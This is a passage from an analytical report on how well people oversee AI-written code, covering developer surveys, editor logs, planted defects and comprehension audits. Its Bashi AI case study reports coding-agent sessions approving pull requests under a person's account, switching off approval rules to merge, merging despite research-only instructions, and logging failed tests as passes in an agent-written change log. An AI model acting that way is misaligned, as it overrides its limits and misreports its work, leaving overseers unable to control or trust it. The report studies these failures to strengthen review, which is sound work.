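These measures reflect how satisfied people were more than how closely they read the code. A developer can write "the download button doesn't work" without looking at the code. Code can also disappear because the agent rewrote it rather than because a person objected. The files opened and tests run in a transcript don't show that the user inspected anything, since the agent usually performed those actions.

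The content of a message can be much better evidence. The developer at the online shop has found the flaw if she writes "you never check whose invoice this is". If she writes nothing, she may have missed it or fixed it herself in the editor.

Researchers can interpret such messages differently. Dissanayake and colleagues studied how participants had checked an agent's code by sorting 216 messages by purpose, such as asking for an explanation or requesting a correction. When the purpose was unclear, they watched video from participants' smart glasses. A second researcher independently classified about a quarter of the material and agreed with the first on 75% of it.

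### Who approved the changes at Bashi AI

Combining transcripts with pull request records can reveal that an agent submitted an approval that appears to come from a person. In *Who Approved This?*, Adam Manji reports how often this happened at Bashi AI, a London startup where he is the technical lead. The company makes software that helps credit funds analyse borrowers' confidential financial documents. It was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, which examines how a company protects customer data, and wanted to use approvals by someone other than each change's author as evidence that it controlled changes to its code.

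The engineering team consisted of Manji and two software engineers. Manji ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel. One session coordinated the work and merged changes, another reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals, and others wrote code. All the sessions used his GitHub account, which also had permission to change the repository's rules.

Those rules required a passing automated test and an approval from an account other than the author's before a change could enter the main branch, the shared version of the code. Until late September 2026, administrators could merge without the approval, and they usually did. From 3 October the rules stayed in force for everyone. Between then and 16 October, the team merged 263 pull requests into the main branch, not counting automated updates to software libraries, and all of them had a valid approval.

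| Account that gave the valid approval | Account that opened the pull request | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer's | Manji's | 185 |
| An engineer's | The other engineer's | 7 |
| Manji's only | An engineer's, with signs of agent use | 57 |
| Manji's only | An engineer's, without such signs | 14 |

An agent session had submitted the only valid approval for the 71 merges (27%) in the last two rows. For 57 of them, an agent had also worked on the change, although GitHub showed one person approving another's work. This team would get a perfect score on a measure of review coverage that counted any approval from a second account.

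The pattern went beyond those 71 merges. From 28 September, when the team started working under the rules, Manji's account approved 86 pull requests across all branches, again excluding the automated updates. A session submitted every approval. The team had intended a session to review an engineer's change, confirm that the tests had passed and approve it through Manji's account.

### Matching commands to approvals

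GitHub records which account approved a change, which revision it approved and when. Manji searched about 2,240 Claude Code transcript files on his computer for commands that approve or merge a pull request, including commands inside scripts, and paired each one with the GitHub event that followed it. He allowed up to ten minutes between a direct command and its event, and up to four hours for a script that waited for tests to finish.

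He then checked a random sample by hand and found that all 15 approval matches and 14 of the 15 merge matches were correct. Because the sample was so small, the true accuracy of the approval matches could be as low as about 80%.

A correct match shows that an agent issued the command, but not who decided that it should. Manji sometimes made the decision himself and had a session pass it on. At other times he left the decision to a session he had told to review the change critically. He didn't record which he had done, and GitHub's records look the same in both cases. Any of those 71 merges may therefore have been his own decision, and nobody can now establish how many were, or whether he read the code.

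Approvals from the engineers' accounts are uncertain too, because Manji didn't have the transcripts from their computers. The true number of agent-submitted approvals could therefore be higher than 71. One engineer said that review agents read the diff, ran the tests and drafted the review. The engineer then checked the findings and decided what to post. When asked whether they had read and understood every changed line, the engineer answered 3 out of 5.

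Even when a person clearly decided to approve a change, the recorded approval can fail to show that it was conditional. On 16 October, the same engineer approved two agent-built pull requests "with one precondition". GitHub stored both as ordinary approvals, and Manji's account merged both before anyone had met the condition.

The transcripts also raised the estimate of how many pull requests were agents' work. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) points out that users can turn off the co-author lines and other markers that agents leave. At Bashi AI, only 229 of 786 merged pull requests (29%) had such a marker. Another 428 came from Manji's account without one. He had transcripts for 342 of these, which confirmed that a session had opened 330. Counting all 428 as agents' work raises the share from 29% to 84%.

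### The core gate check

Manji also tested whether the approval rules had worked, using GitHub's stored records instead of trusting that the rules had been switched on. For each pull request, his check takes the final revision before the merge and applies two conditions:

1. An account other than the author's approved that exact revision before the merge, and the approval still stood.
2. The latest run of the required test on that revision started and finished before the merge, and it passed.

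The revision matters because code often changes after someone approves it. If the shop's colleague approves the invoice function at 14:50 and the agent submits a correction at 14:55, she hasn't approved the version that customers will use. GitHub can cancel an approval when this happens. At Bashi AI it did so 106 times between 28 September and 16 October, on a quarter of the pull requests. The timing of the test also matters, because a test that finishes after the merge couldn't have stopped it.

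| Period | Merges | Met both conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 27 September | 391 | 103 (26%) |
| 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 (69%) |
| From 3 October, all branches | 273 | 267 (98%) |
| From 3 October, main branch only | 263 | 263 (100%) |

Most of the early failures lacked a valid approval, at a time when administrators didn't need one. The failures in the middle period are more revealing, because agents had switched the rules off. On 29 September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the rule ten seconds later. Over the next two days, sessions repeatedly suspended the rules for single merges under a recorded emergency procedure. With the rules off, a script misread GitHub's summary of the test results and logged four merges as having passed, although the test had failed in three of them and hadn't started in the fourth.

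The six failures after 3 October all came from one command. Agents had split a redesign into eight pull requests, each building on the one below, and an engineer had approved all eight. On 14 October an agent merged the upper seven in 58 seconds, each into the one below it. Each merge changed the next pull request to be merged, so six of the approvals no longer applied to the code the agent was merging, and no tests had run on the new versions.

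GitHub allowed these merges because the rules didn't cover the working branches where they took place. The tests passed about ten minutes later, and the combined change, 1,325 lines in 56 files, received a new approval and a passing test before it entered the main branch. The team's rules allowed all this, but anyone reading the history would see the technical lead merging seven pull requests in under a minute.

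The check is useful for finding places where the rules didn't apply, and other teams could run it on their own records. But it compares only accounts, revisions and times, so the 71 merges with agent-submitted approvals pass it, and a team could score 100% even if nobody had read the code.

### How far the case reaches

Bashi AI is one small firm, and full enforcement lasted two weeks. The 27% figure reflects how three people divided their work, so it is weak evidence of how common agent-submitted approvals are elsewhere. But wherever agents use people's accounts, an agent's approval can appear under a person's name.

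Manji studied a process he had designed. He chose which incidents to record, and he manages the two engineers who answered his questions. He also used Claude to help analyse the data and write the paper. His main finding doesn't flatter him, so he probably didn't exaggerate how well the process worked, but an outside researcher might have found problems he overlooked.

Claude Code deletes transcripts after about 30 days, so the surviving ones begin on 14 September. They cover the whole period from 28 September but little of the time before. Bashi AI's GitHub plan did not include access to the log of past rule changes, so Manji had to reconstruct that history from the transcripts and a change log. Agents had helped to write the change log, and it listed the four untested or failed merges as passes.

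### Recording the decision as well as the account

Manji mainly recommends recording who made a decision separately from which account carried it out. Each agent would have its own account, and only people would hold the credentials for approvals that count. Separate accounts aren't enough on GitHub, because an account that can open pull requests can also review them. A team can address this by naming only people as "code owners", who are responsible for parts of the code, and requiring a code owner's approval.

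A written note of who decided to approve a change helps only if agents can't write it themselves. If an agent session can add "approved by Adam" to a pull request, the note is no more reliable than the approval it is supposed to explain.

Agents also shouldn't be able to change the rules that apply to them. Agent sessions had issued every rule change that Manji found in the transcripts. Telling agents what not to do had proved unreliable. In August, a session told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests. Of the 45 standing corrections the team had written for its agents, a technical mechanism fully enforced only three, and 35 were only text.

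Other proposals concern the reviewers. Someone who wants a condition met should request changes instead of approving with a comment. A team should agree on what an approval means, since one engineer used it to mean having checked the agents' findings, not having read every line. Separate accounts could show that a person made the decision, but not that the person had read the change, so Manji also suggests occasionally asking reviewers what they read and what they leave to agents and tests.

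He has not yet tested most of this. The team adopted only one of the eight items on his checklist during the study, a fix that makes merge scripts read the required test's own result. Three days after the study ended, agents were still using his account. He planned to give them their own accounts before the auditor arrived and to disclose the approvals they had already submitted.

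## How developers' own accounts compare with the records

An approval doesn't show whether the reviewer understood the change, so researchers also ask reviewers directly. Their answers depend on memory and candour, and often on how the question is worded.

### What "48% always check" means

In Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), 96% of developers said they don't fully trust AI-generated code to be functionally correct, and only 48% said they always check it before committing it (saving a version of it in the project's history). Both figures made headlines. The company surveyed 1,149 people online in October 2025, all of whom wrote code or managed developers and had used AI in their jobs within the past year.

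Sonar asked respondents how far they agreed with a series of statements. Only 4% completely agreed with "I trust that AI code is functionally correct". The other 96% includes people who somewhat agreed and people who had no view either way. Many careful developers might also decline to agree completely with the same statement about a colleague's code, but the report has no such comparison.

The 48% are those who completely agreed with the statement "I always check my AI-generated or assisted code before committing it". The report's chart suggests that another 27% somewhat agreed, 11% neither agreed nor disagreed, and 14% disagreed. Someone who checks 19 changes out of 20 could not truthfully agree completely. In the same survey, 95% said they spent at least some effort reviewing, testing and correcting AI output, and 59% called that effort moderate or substantial. Since 52% did not completely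 agree that they always check, and at most 5% make no effort, at least 47% of respondents say they make some effort to check AI output but don't fully claim to check it every time.

Some press coverage lost the distinction between not always checking AI-generated code and not checking it. An ITPro headline said developers "are failing to check AI-generated code", and the article reported that fewer than half review it before committing, leaving out the word "always". TechRadar's *Devs don't trust AI code* kept "always" in the text, but its headline claimed that many developers "still don't check it anyways". Sonar's press release had encouraged this reading by calling the contrast between the two figures a "critical disconnect".

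The figures are compatible. A developer can doubt AI code in general and still commit an AI's spelling correction without reading it. She can also check code after committing it. For example, the developer at the online shop might commit the agent's invoice function to her own working branch, then read every line in the pull request and correct it there. She would have to disagree with the survey's statement, even though she checked all the code before it reached the shop's customers.

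The 48% is also a share of people, so it is consistent with different shares of code being checked. Suppose everyone produces the same number of changes, and the 48% check all of theirs. If the others check 90% of theirs, people check about 95% of all changes. If the others check only half, the total is 74%.

Sonar sells SonarQube, a program that looks for faults in code automatically, so it has a reason to emphasise the people who don't always check AI-generated code. This doesn't make the survey's counts wrong. In the report's last chapter, Sonar calls the product "the essential verification layer for AI code", and in its summary it adds that SonarQube users are 44% less likely to have outages caused by AI-generated code. That comparison doesn't show that the tool prevented the outages, because companies that buy such a tool may also test more or employ more experienced staff.

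### A team's rule and a developer's habit

LeadDev, a publisher and conference organiser for engineering managers, ran a survey on how teams release AI-generated code. LeadDev's *Use of AI has us creating more code than we can review* (2026) describes manual review as the bottleneck in that process. One finding concerns teams that "still require manual human review for every single line" of AI-generated code.

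A requirement is a team's rule, while Sonar asked about each person's own habit at an earlier point in the work. The online shop might require a colleague to read every line before a merge. Its manager could then report full manual review and its developer could say she sometimes commits an agent's code unread, and both would be telling the truth. In another company, every developer might check everything without a rule requiring it. If one survey produced a much higher percentage than the other, that wouldn't show that either group was exaggerating.

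An organisation's practice can also differ from its rules. LeadDev's report covers the "guardrail gap", the difference between the safeguards organisations say they have and those they actually have. For example, most of the open-source projects that Beller and colleagues first considered claimed to review code routinely but didn't review every change.

### What reviewers say about AI-authored pull requests

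Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked more detailed questions about review. Their 239 respondents came from 31 countries, and 78% had reviewed at least ten pull requests they regarded as mainly AI-written. Each respondent answered matching questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests.

When asked how much they trusted the code before inspecting it, 64.9% of respondents rated AI-authored pull requests lower than human-authored ones, 24.3% rated both the same, and 10.9% rated the AI-authored ones higher. Respondents also described different standards for approving the two.

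| Share of respondents | Human-authored | AI-authored |
|---|---|---|
| Have high or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Have low or very low initial trust | 6.7% | 40.2% |
| Approve mainly once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approve mainly once they can reason through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would block a change over a doubt they can't resolve in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
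| Would approve it and write down the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |

Respondents selected about three methods for verifying difficult logic whether a human or an AI wrote the change (averages of 3.03 and 2.90, respectively), but the mix of methods differed. For AI-authored changes, more respondents said they ran or inspected tests (65.0%, against 52.1% for human-authored changes), and more said they rewrote part of the logic themselves (20.5%, against 11.1%).

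The share of respondents who said they relied mainly on reasoning through critical cases nearly doubled for AI-authored changes, but the share who said they mentally simulated the code fell from 56.4% to 46.2%. These answers are hard to reconcile. Respondents may have meant that they reason about the results of running the code, or the two questions, which used different formats, may have prompted different answers about much the same activity.

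A second paper, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), covers how reviewers decide whether a change deserves their time. Respondents considered eight kinds of change that had passed automated tests. The gap between human and AI changes was largest for refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does. Without further explanation, 52.3% of respondents would probably accept a refactoring by a person, and 19.7% would probably accept one by an AI system. For login and other security-sensitive code, the shares were 8.4% and 5.4%.

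The two papers almost certainly report the same survey. They have the same four authors and describe the same recruitment, 261 responses, 22 exclusions and mix of countries. The second paper therefore adds detail but doesn't independently confirm the first.

### Why sincere answers can mislead

Rahman and colleagues warn in both papers that self-reports can differ from practice because of recall bias and social desirability. For example, a reviewer who approved 30 changes last month probably remembers the one that caused an outage better than the 20 she skimmed without consequences. Her answer may describe how she handles memorable changes rather than typical ones.

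Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make one look good. Few people want to admit, even anonymously, that they approve code unread. In a survey by Rahman and colleagues, only 12.6% of respondents said they would close a newcomer's suspected "drive-by" pull request if it looked like unmodified AI output. Yet Hora and colleagues found that closing pull requests aggressively was the most common countermeasure in the project policies they examined. To explain the difference, Rahman and colleagues suggest that individual reviewers may be more patient than overloaded projects, but also that some respondents may have wanted to appear fair.

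A questionnaire's layout can add to both problems. In this one, each question about human-authored changes came first, with the matching question about AI-authored changes on the same page, which encourages people to report a contrast. The AI version of the question about accepting unexplained changes also put more emphasis on human explanation. Rahman and colleagues therefore treat the reported differences as upper limits on the effect of authorship.

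Rahman and colleagues defend their results by pointing out that the answers weren't uniformly strict. More than a third of respondents trusted AI-authored changes at least as much as human-authored ones, and about half gave the same main reason for approving both kinds. This is good evidence that respondents didn't all give the answer they thought the researchers wanted, but it doesn't show how many did.

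The people who answered the survey may also differ from those who didn't. Reviewers with strong opinions about AI-written code, for example, may have been more willing to take part. The researchers found 3,873 public email addresses of suitable developers and advertised the survey on LinkedIn too. If they emailed every address, at most about 6% of those developers gave a usable response.

Sonar's agree-or-disagree format is also prone to acquiescence, the tendency of some people to agree with whatever statement they see. To reduce it, Rahman and colleagues asked respondents to choose between specific actions or levels of trust instead. Acquiescence and social desirability would both raise the number of people who say they always check. The 48% figure may therefore overstate how many developers actually do, even though the headlines greatly overstated how many never check.

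Answers to two questions on the same subject can also give different impressions. In Sonar's survey, 75% agreed that AI reduces the time they spend on "toil", meaning work that frustrates them or slows them down. But when respondents estimated how much of their week went on toil, frequent and occasional AI users gave similar answers, averaging between 23% and 25%. Both results could be accurate, since frequent users may have had more toil to begin with.

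Developers also answer differently when a question names the topic. Few of those surveyed by Braz and Bacchelli mentioned security unprompted, but most said they always considered it when asked about it.

### Stated distrust and recorded decisions

Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues that tested whether any distrust of AI-authored code leads reviewers to reject it more often. Each of 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed code revision labelled as written by either a human or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, but complexity did, with developers accepting more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

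Rahman's respondents may still have described themselves accurately. The experiment tested different people, and a label on a short revision leaves out much of what respondents said they considered. In the survey, 77.9% said an author's track record influenced their trust in human-authored changes. At work, for example, a reviewer may know that the author has maintained that part of the program for years. An experiment that leaves out the track record may remove much of the reason for trusting human authors more.

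Other records fit the survey better. According to Rahman and colleagues, Zhong and colleagues found in 278,790 review conversations that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-generated code than with human-written code. Stricter reviewing could explain this difference, but so could code that needed more corrections.

### Survey answers beside two years of editor logs

*Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared developers' perceptions with behaviour on a larger scale, using a survey and logs. Several of the researchers work at JetBrains, which makes code editors and an AI assistant for them. The team surveyed 62 developers who used AI, and analysed more than 151 million events logged between October 2022 and October 2024 on 800 devices belonging to other people. The owners of 400 devices had used the JetBrains assistant at least once a month from April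 2024, and the owners of the other 400 had never used it during the two years.

The logs didn't directly measure most of what the survey asked about, so the researchers used rough substitutes. They counted deletions as a sign of editing and returns to the editor window as a sign of switching between tasks. The last two columns below give the average month-to-month change in each count.

| Subject | Survey: increased with AI | Survey: no change | Logged measure | AI users | Non-users |
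|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 82.3% | – | Characters typed | +587 | +75 |
| Editing one's own code | 43.5% | 50.0% | Deletions | +102 | +7.6 |
| Using code from elsewhere | 37.1% | 43.5% | Pastes from outside the editor | +1 | +0.4 |
| Switching between tasks | 25.8% | 53.2% | Returns to the editor window | +6.4 | −7.6 |

The data don't fully support Sergeyuk and colleagues' conclusion that AI changes developers' work in ways they often don't notice. Far more survey respondents reported an increase in editing than a decrease (43.5% against 6.5%), which is consistent with the rise in deletions in the logs. The respondents who noticed no change may have been right about their own work, since the logs came from other people.

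The questions and the logs also measured different things. The survey defined a context switch as a move between tasks or thought processes, while the logs counted every return from another window. A developer who looks up a function in her browser and comes back hasn't necessarily changed tasks. Similarly, the logs counted every press of the backspace key as a deletion, and people who type more correct more typos. AI users made about 17 extra deletions for every 100 extra characters they typed, compared with about 10 for non-users. Much of the rise in deletions could therefore come from typing more rather than from reworking the assistant's code.

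Some of the changes were also too gradual for people to notice easily. An increase of 6.4 window switches a month, continued for two years, adds up to about 154 more switches a month, or about seven per working day. The increase in pasting was roughly one more paste per working day. A developer could have followed the trend in the logs and still answered "no change".

The two groups of device owners may also have differed in ways unrelated to AI, since people who adopted the assistant were already more active in their editors. Some "non-users" may have used ChatGPT in a browser. Elsewhere in their paper, Sergeyuk and colleagues say that the survey answers and logs aren't interchangeable measures of the same thing, which describes their results better. None of their measures covers review, so a rise in deletions doesn't show whether anyone read the code that remained.

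### When people misjudge their own speed

A 2025 trial provides stronger evidence that developers can misjudge their own work. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared experienced open-source developers' estimates with measured times. According to Sergeyuk and colleagues, AI assistance made tasks take 19% longer, but the developers believed it had made them faster.

The trial used tools from early 2025, so it is a poor guide to how much current AI systems speed up or slow down work. The developers' misjudgement is more relevant here. They were wrong about the direction of the effect, not just its size, even though they were judging something as concrete as how long their own tasks took. One possible reason is that work feels faster when it takes less effort, even if it takes more time.

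The trial measured speed, so it provides no direct evidence about review. Developers who misjudge how long a task took might still know whether they read a diff. But judging how thoroughly they read it is probably at least as hard as judging time, because they have no equivalent of a clock to check against.

### When a difference is a gap

A difference between developers' accounts and the records shows a gap between what developers say and what they do only if both sources cover the same people, period and code, and use the same definition of review.

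Suppose the colleague at the online shop says that she reviewed all the agent's changes in September. GitHub shows 30 merged changes by the agent and her approval on 20 of them. She may have exaggerated, or she may not have been counting the other ten because they belong to a part of the program that she doesn't look after. She may also have read some in her editor and discussed them with the developer in person, or read five of them on 1 October, after the researchers' cut-off date. Researchers would have to rule out these other explanations before concluding that her account was wrong.

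Meeting the four conditions shows that a developer's account and the record disagree, but researchers still need to find out which is wrong. It could be the record, since an editor's log misses anything she read on GitHub.

The comparisons in this and earlier sections vary a great deal by this test:

| Comparison | Same people | Same period and code | Same definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in a solution and whether it still had the planted defect (*Looks Fine to Me*) | Yes | Yes | Nearly |
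| Belief that a solution was secure and the flaws in it (Mousavi and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Partly, as the researchers' standard was stricter |
| Estimated and measured effect of AI on working time (METR) | Yes | Yes | Yes, but for speed |
| Reviewing labelled code "in the same way" and time spent looking at it (Khojah and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Perceived changes in work and editor logs (Sergeyuk and colleagues) | No | No | No |
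| Trust in AI-authored changes (Rahman and colleagues) and acceptance of labelled code (Singh and colleagues) | No | No | No |

The first three comparisons are good evidence that people misjudge their work, but none compares how someone said they reviewed a change with how they actually reviewed it. In the first two, people were confident in code that still had a fault. They may have described their checking accurately but overestimated what it would catch. The eye-tracking comparison comes closer, but the time a reviewer spends looking doesn't measure the standards she applies.

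In Sonar's survey, 36% of respondents said that AI-generated code had made them more rigorous in reviewing code quality. At the company studied by He and colleagues, people reviewed a smaller share of pull requests as AI use grew. These findings describe different people, so combining them does not establish a gap between what developers say and what they do. Both could be true even within one company if reviewers examined the riskiest changes more closely and left the rest to AI reviewers.

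A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could ask a reviewer which files she opened in a change she approved that morning and whether she ran the code, then compare her answers with a log covering both her editor and the pull request page. Her answers about one recent change would be less prone to memory errors than an answer about what she "always" does. Repeating this over many changes would show how far reviewers' accounts can replace records, and whether people overstate some activities more than others.

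### What only the reviewer can explain

Logs record what reviewers do but not why, and the reasons can change what the records mean. For example, pull requests by agents sometimes wait a long time for a first review. Some of this delay may be deliberate, even though it looks like a queue in the records. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 64.9% of respondents said that a vague or generic AI-written description makes them postpone or skip an AI-authored pull request, and 13.4% said they now review such pull requests last.

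The survey also suggests another reason people leave fewer comments on agents' changes. Of the 195 respondents who gave substantive answers about communication, 54 (28%) described being more direct or doing less teaching when AI wrote the code. One called reviews of AI code "purely transactional". Respondents also ranked eight review activities by the time they took, and writing feedback ranked lower for AI-authored changes than for human-authored ones. A reviewer who used to explain a pattern to a junior colleague may see no point in explaining it to an agent, and so would write fewer comments even if she read just as closely. This explanation relies on reviewers' own accounts and is flattering to them, so it doesn't rule out that they also read less.

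Reviewers can also explain why they distrust a sign that usually reassures them. A record can show that a change passed its tests, but not that the reviewer disregarded the result because the agent had also written the tests. One respondent told Rahman and colleagues, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code." Others worried that nobody would be able to explain the change later. Unclear ownership was a reason to stop reviewing AI-written changes for 29.3% of respondents, compared with 14.6% for human-written changes. A log doesn't distinguish reviewers who stop for this reason from those who take a break.

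A developer interviewed by Sergeyuk and colleagues said of AI-written code, "I triple-check it, and even then, I still feel a bit uneasy." A log might record the three checks, but only the developer could report the unease. Neither would establish whether the developer understood the code, and asking "did you understand it?" would produce just another self-report. To test understanding, a researcher could ask what an invoice function does when a customer enters someone else's invoice number.

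People's accounts of their intentions and reasons are most useful when researchers collect them soon after the event and use a record to prompt memory. Mozannar and colleagues did this by having programmers label their own screen recordings. The labels could still be wrong, but they covered the same minutes and the same code as the log.

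## What the measures say about the quality of human oversight

To judge how well people oversee AI-written code, a team needs to know how likely those people are to stop a faulty change. This requires someone to send the change for review, a reviewer to examine it and detect the fault, and the team to act on the objection.

### The chance of stopping a faulty change

Each step matters only for the faulty changes that got through the step before, so the overall chance is the product of four conditional probabilities. With invented numbers for the online shop:

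0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.126

Out of 1,000 faulty changes, developers send 700 for review. People examine 350 of those and detect the fault in 140. The team fixes 126, and the other 874 faulty changes reach customers.

| Step | Illustrative chance | Instrument | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone sends the change for review | 0.7 | Pull request records | An agent may have submitted the approval, as at Bashi AI |
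| A person examines it | 0.5 | Editor logs, eye tracking | An open file may go unread |
| The person detects the fault | 0.4 | Seeded defects | The result depends on which faults researchers choose |
| The team acts on the objection | 0.9 | Later revisions, session transcripts | A repair may be incomplete |

Seven of every eight faulty changes at this shop get through, but the figures a manager would see look healthy because people review 70% of changes and developers resolve 90% of objections. If people reviewed every change, with no other improvement, the shop would stop 18% of the faulty ones. If reviewers instead examined everything they already receive, it would stop 25%. Pull request records would show only the first of these improvements, which is the smaller one.

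Many published detection rates cover several steps, so they can't simply go into the third row. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants repaired 39% of silent defects. That figure already reflects failures by people who barely examined the code and by people who found a defect but couldn't fix it, so multiplying it by 0.5 and 0.9 would count those failures twice. The study's detailed results partly separate these steps. Participants recognised 32 of 71 defects (45%) and repaired 28 of those 32 (88%).

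### Why averages mislead

The calculation requires figures for faulty changes alone, but most records cover all changes together. Suppose the shop makes 1,000 changes, of which 200 affect payments or logins. A hundred changes are faulty, half of them among those 200. If the shop reviews 70% of its changes, made up of all 200 risky ones and 500 of the others, reviewers receive about 81 of the faulty changes. If the same 70% is made up of 60 risky changes and 640 others, they receive about 55.

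An overall rate gives every fault the same weight. If ten of a hundred faults expose customers' data, a team that stops 13 of the hundred may have stopped all ten of these or none. Teams should therefore calculate rates separately for different kinds of change, even though each group will contain fewer cases.

### Planting defects in live review

Examination and detection are the hardest steps to measure in ordinary work. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands suggests a way to measure them by planting faults among the changes people review in their jobs.

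Reviewers would first agree to have faults planted in some changes over the coming months, without knowing which ones. The developers whose changes are altered should agree too, since reviewers may object to their work. A coordinator then adds a fault to a real change and keeps a private record of it. An automated check must block that version from merging, whatever the reviewer decides. After the decision, the coordinator explains the test, removes the fault and asks the reviewer to review the clean version, which should need a new approval even if the reviewer approved the faulty one.

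Editor logs could help separate reviewers who never opened the faulty file from those who opened it and saw nothing wrong. Objections to unaltered changes would give only a rough false alarm rate, because some of those changes will have real faults.

Because reviewers know about the tests and may take extra care, a short trial would probably overstate how well they normally perform. The organisers can't remove this effect without testing reviewers who haven't consented, but they can reduce it by planting faults rarely and running the test for months. If a company keeps planting faults indefinitely, the extra care becomes part of its ordinary practice, and the measured rate is a fair measure of that practice.

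A small team would need a long time to measure its reviewers' catch rate precisely. If reviewers catch eight of 20 planted faults, the 95% interval for the catch rate runs from 22% to 61%. Narrowing it to about ten points either side takes roughly 92 faults. A team that makes 100 changes a week and plants one fault per 50 changes would need most of a year to plant that many.

Bodkin and colleagues describe two related proposals by Chan and colleagues (2026). In oversight red-teaming, a company directs an AI system to sabotage its research and checks whether its safeguards detect the sabotage. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the proposal concentrates on automated safeguards, but a company could test its human reviewers in the same way. In an oversight retrospective, the company looks up how much review each known defect received. This avoids planting defects, but it leaves out those that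 nobody has found.

### Comprehension audits

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed testing whether people understand the work they approve. Independent auditors would question the people responsible for a piece of work, much as examiners question a student about a thesis. The researchers designed these comprehension audits for companies that use AI to develop more advanced AI.

The auditors first learn the company's systems, then follow its projects and choose what to audit. They pick some work at random and some because of warning signs, such as a drop in review comments. One audit might cover a finished experiment or a new training method, which can involve hundreds of commits across many pull requests. The auditors study the code and records before telling the team, and give only short notice so that people can't learn the material just for the audit.

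In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, the contributors explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI tools to find and display files, but not to answer questions. At least one contributor must be able to answer questions about each important aspect of the work. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because researchers don't know.

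The auditors then grade the work as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure, and a single critical gap means a failure. The company must pause any release that depends on failed work until the team has fixed the gap. After repeated failures, a whole unit can lose its authority to release anything. Teams can appeal, and the company must not punish individuals for a poor result.

Bodkin and colleagues argue that approval means little if the approver doesn't understand the work. They know of no published scheme for frontier AI that requires this understanding for development to continue. They also expect people to behave differently if they might be audited, citing an experiment by Mosier and colleagues (1996) in which people who felt accountable for decisions checked more and relied less on automation.

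Sampling keeps the number of audits down. If a share f of all contributions would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, auditing 17 of them gives a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If a tenth would fail, auditing 22 gives a 90% chance.

The researchers propose a pilot of at least 22 audits. Two auditors would work full-time for about three months, or roughly 1,000 hours between them. The company's staff would spend about 150 hours, mostly in four-person meetings. That comes to about 45 auditor hours and seven staff hours per audit, not counting the company's work to onboard the auditors and give them access. A frontier AI company could easily spare that much time, but the online shop could not do so for an invoice button. Bodkin and colleagues suggest adapting the method for ordinary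 software as future research.

Nobody has yet tried the audits. Finding one failure wouldn't show how common failures are. Even if all 17 audits passed, that would be only mildly reassuring, because the true failure rate could still be as high as about 16%.

The pilot might also find few gaps because staff understand their work well, or because the questions are too easy. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot can't tell which explanation is right. The auditors could test the second explanation by also questioning a few employees who had no part in the work. If those employees pass, the questions are too easy.

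One of the pilot's criteria for success is too lenient. It requires two auditors to agree on at least 90% of their ratings for each topic. If each auditor passed 95% of topics at random, they would agree about 90.5% of the time. A measure that corrects for chance agreement, such as kappa, would be more informative.

Understanding is also only part of oversight. A team may pass because one member knows the code well, even if the person who approved it never read it. A developer may be able to explain the invoice function's design without realising that it lacks an ownership check. The grading rules cover security and unusual inputs, but the auditors would have to think to ask whose invoices a customer can open. Comprehension audits are therefore better evidence of whether people examined the code than of whether they would detect its faults. Planted defects could provide some of the missing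 evidence about detection.

### The case for ending human review

One response to people's unreliable fault detection is to give most code inspection to coding agents. Monperrus (2026) argues for this in *The End of Code Review*, claiming that agents can find defects, enforce style, explain the code and keep a team informed at lower cost than human reviewers.

He considers it a dead end to have agents write code and people review all of it. He thinks reviewers approve such code because it looks right and passes its tests, while the review queue grows as agents write more. He also cites evidence that developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review. As agents improve, fewer faults remain that only a person would catch, and he thinks there are now too few to justify the time spent on review.

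Under his proposal, an independent agent would approve routine changes. People would still decide on high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable.

The evidence on approval fatigue and silent approvals supports much of Monperrus's criticism of human review. But he presents no new data, and showing that people are poor at detecting faults doesn't establish that agents can take over. Whether they can depends on how many faults people catch that agents would miss.

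His most prominent evidence comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents repair real problems in open-source Python projects. Their success rate rose from under 2% to over 70% in about two years. The benchmark measures how well agents write repairs, not how well they review someone else's, and its tests are lenient. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that 18.6% of the repairs that passed those tests failed a stricter set.

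### What automated reviewers miss

The benchmark of known bugs by Yang and colleagues compares human reviewers with agents more directly, and its results support using both. A team that replaced its reviewers with the best agent would miss about a fifth of the bugs those reviewers catch before merging. But the agent also found 64.2% of the bugs that had got past human review, so a team that relied on human reviewers alone would miss even more.

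Yang and colleagues put the combined detection rate at 82.1%, compared with 71.9% for the agent alone and 50% for people alone. The 50% reflects the benchmark's design rather than a measured human detection rate, because the researchers included equal numbers of bugs found before and after merging and counted the first group as caught by people. The 82.1% also depends on this even split, since it averages 100% for the bugs found before merging and 64.2%, the agent's rate, for those found after. If reviewers had caught only a fifth of the known bugs, the same method would give 71% for the combination and 67% for the agent alone, so the benefit of adding people could be much smaller in practice than 10 points.

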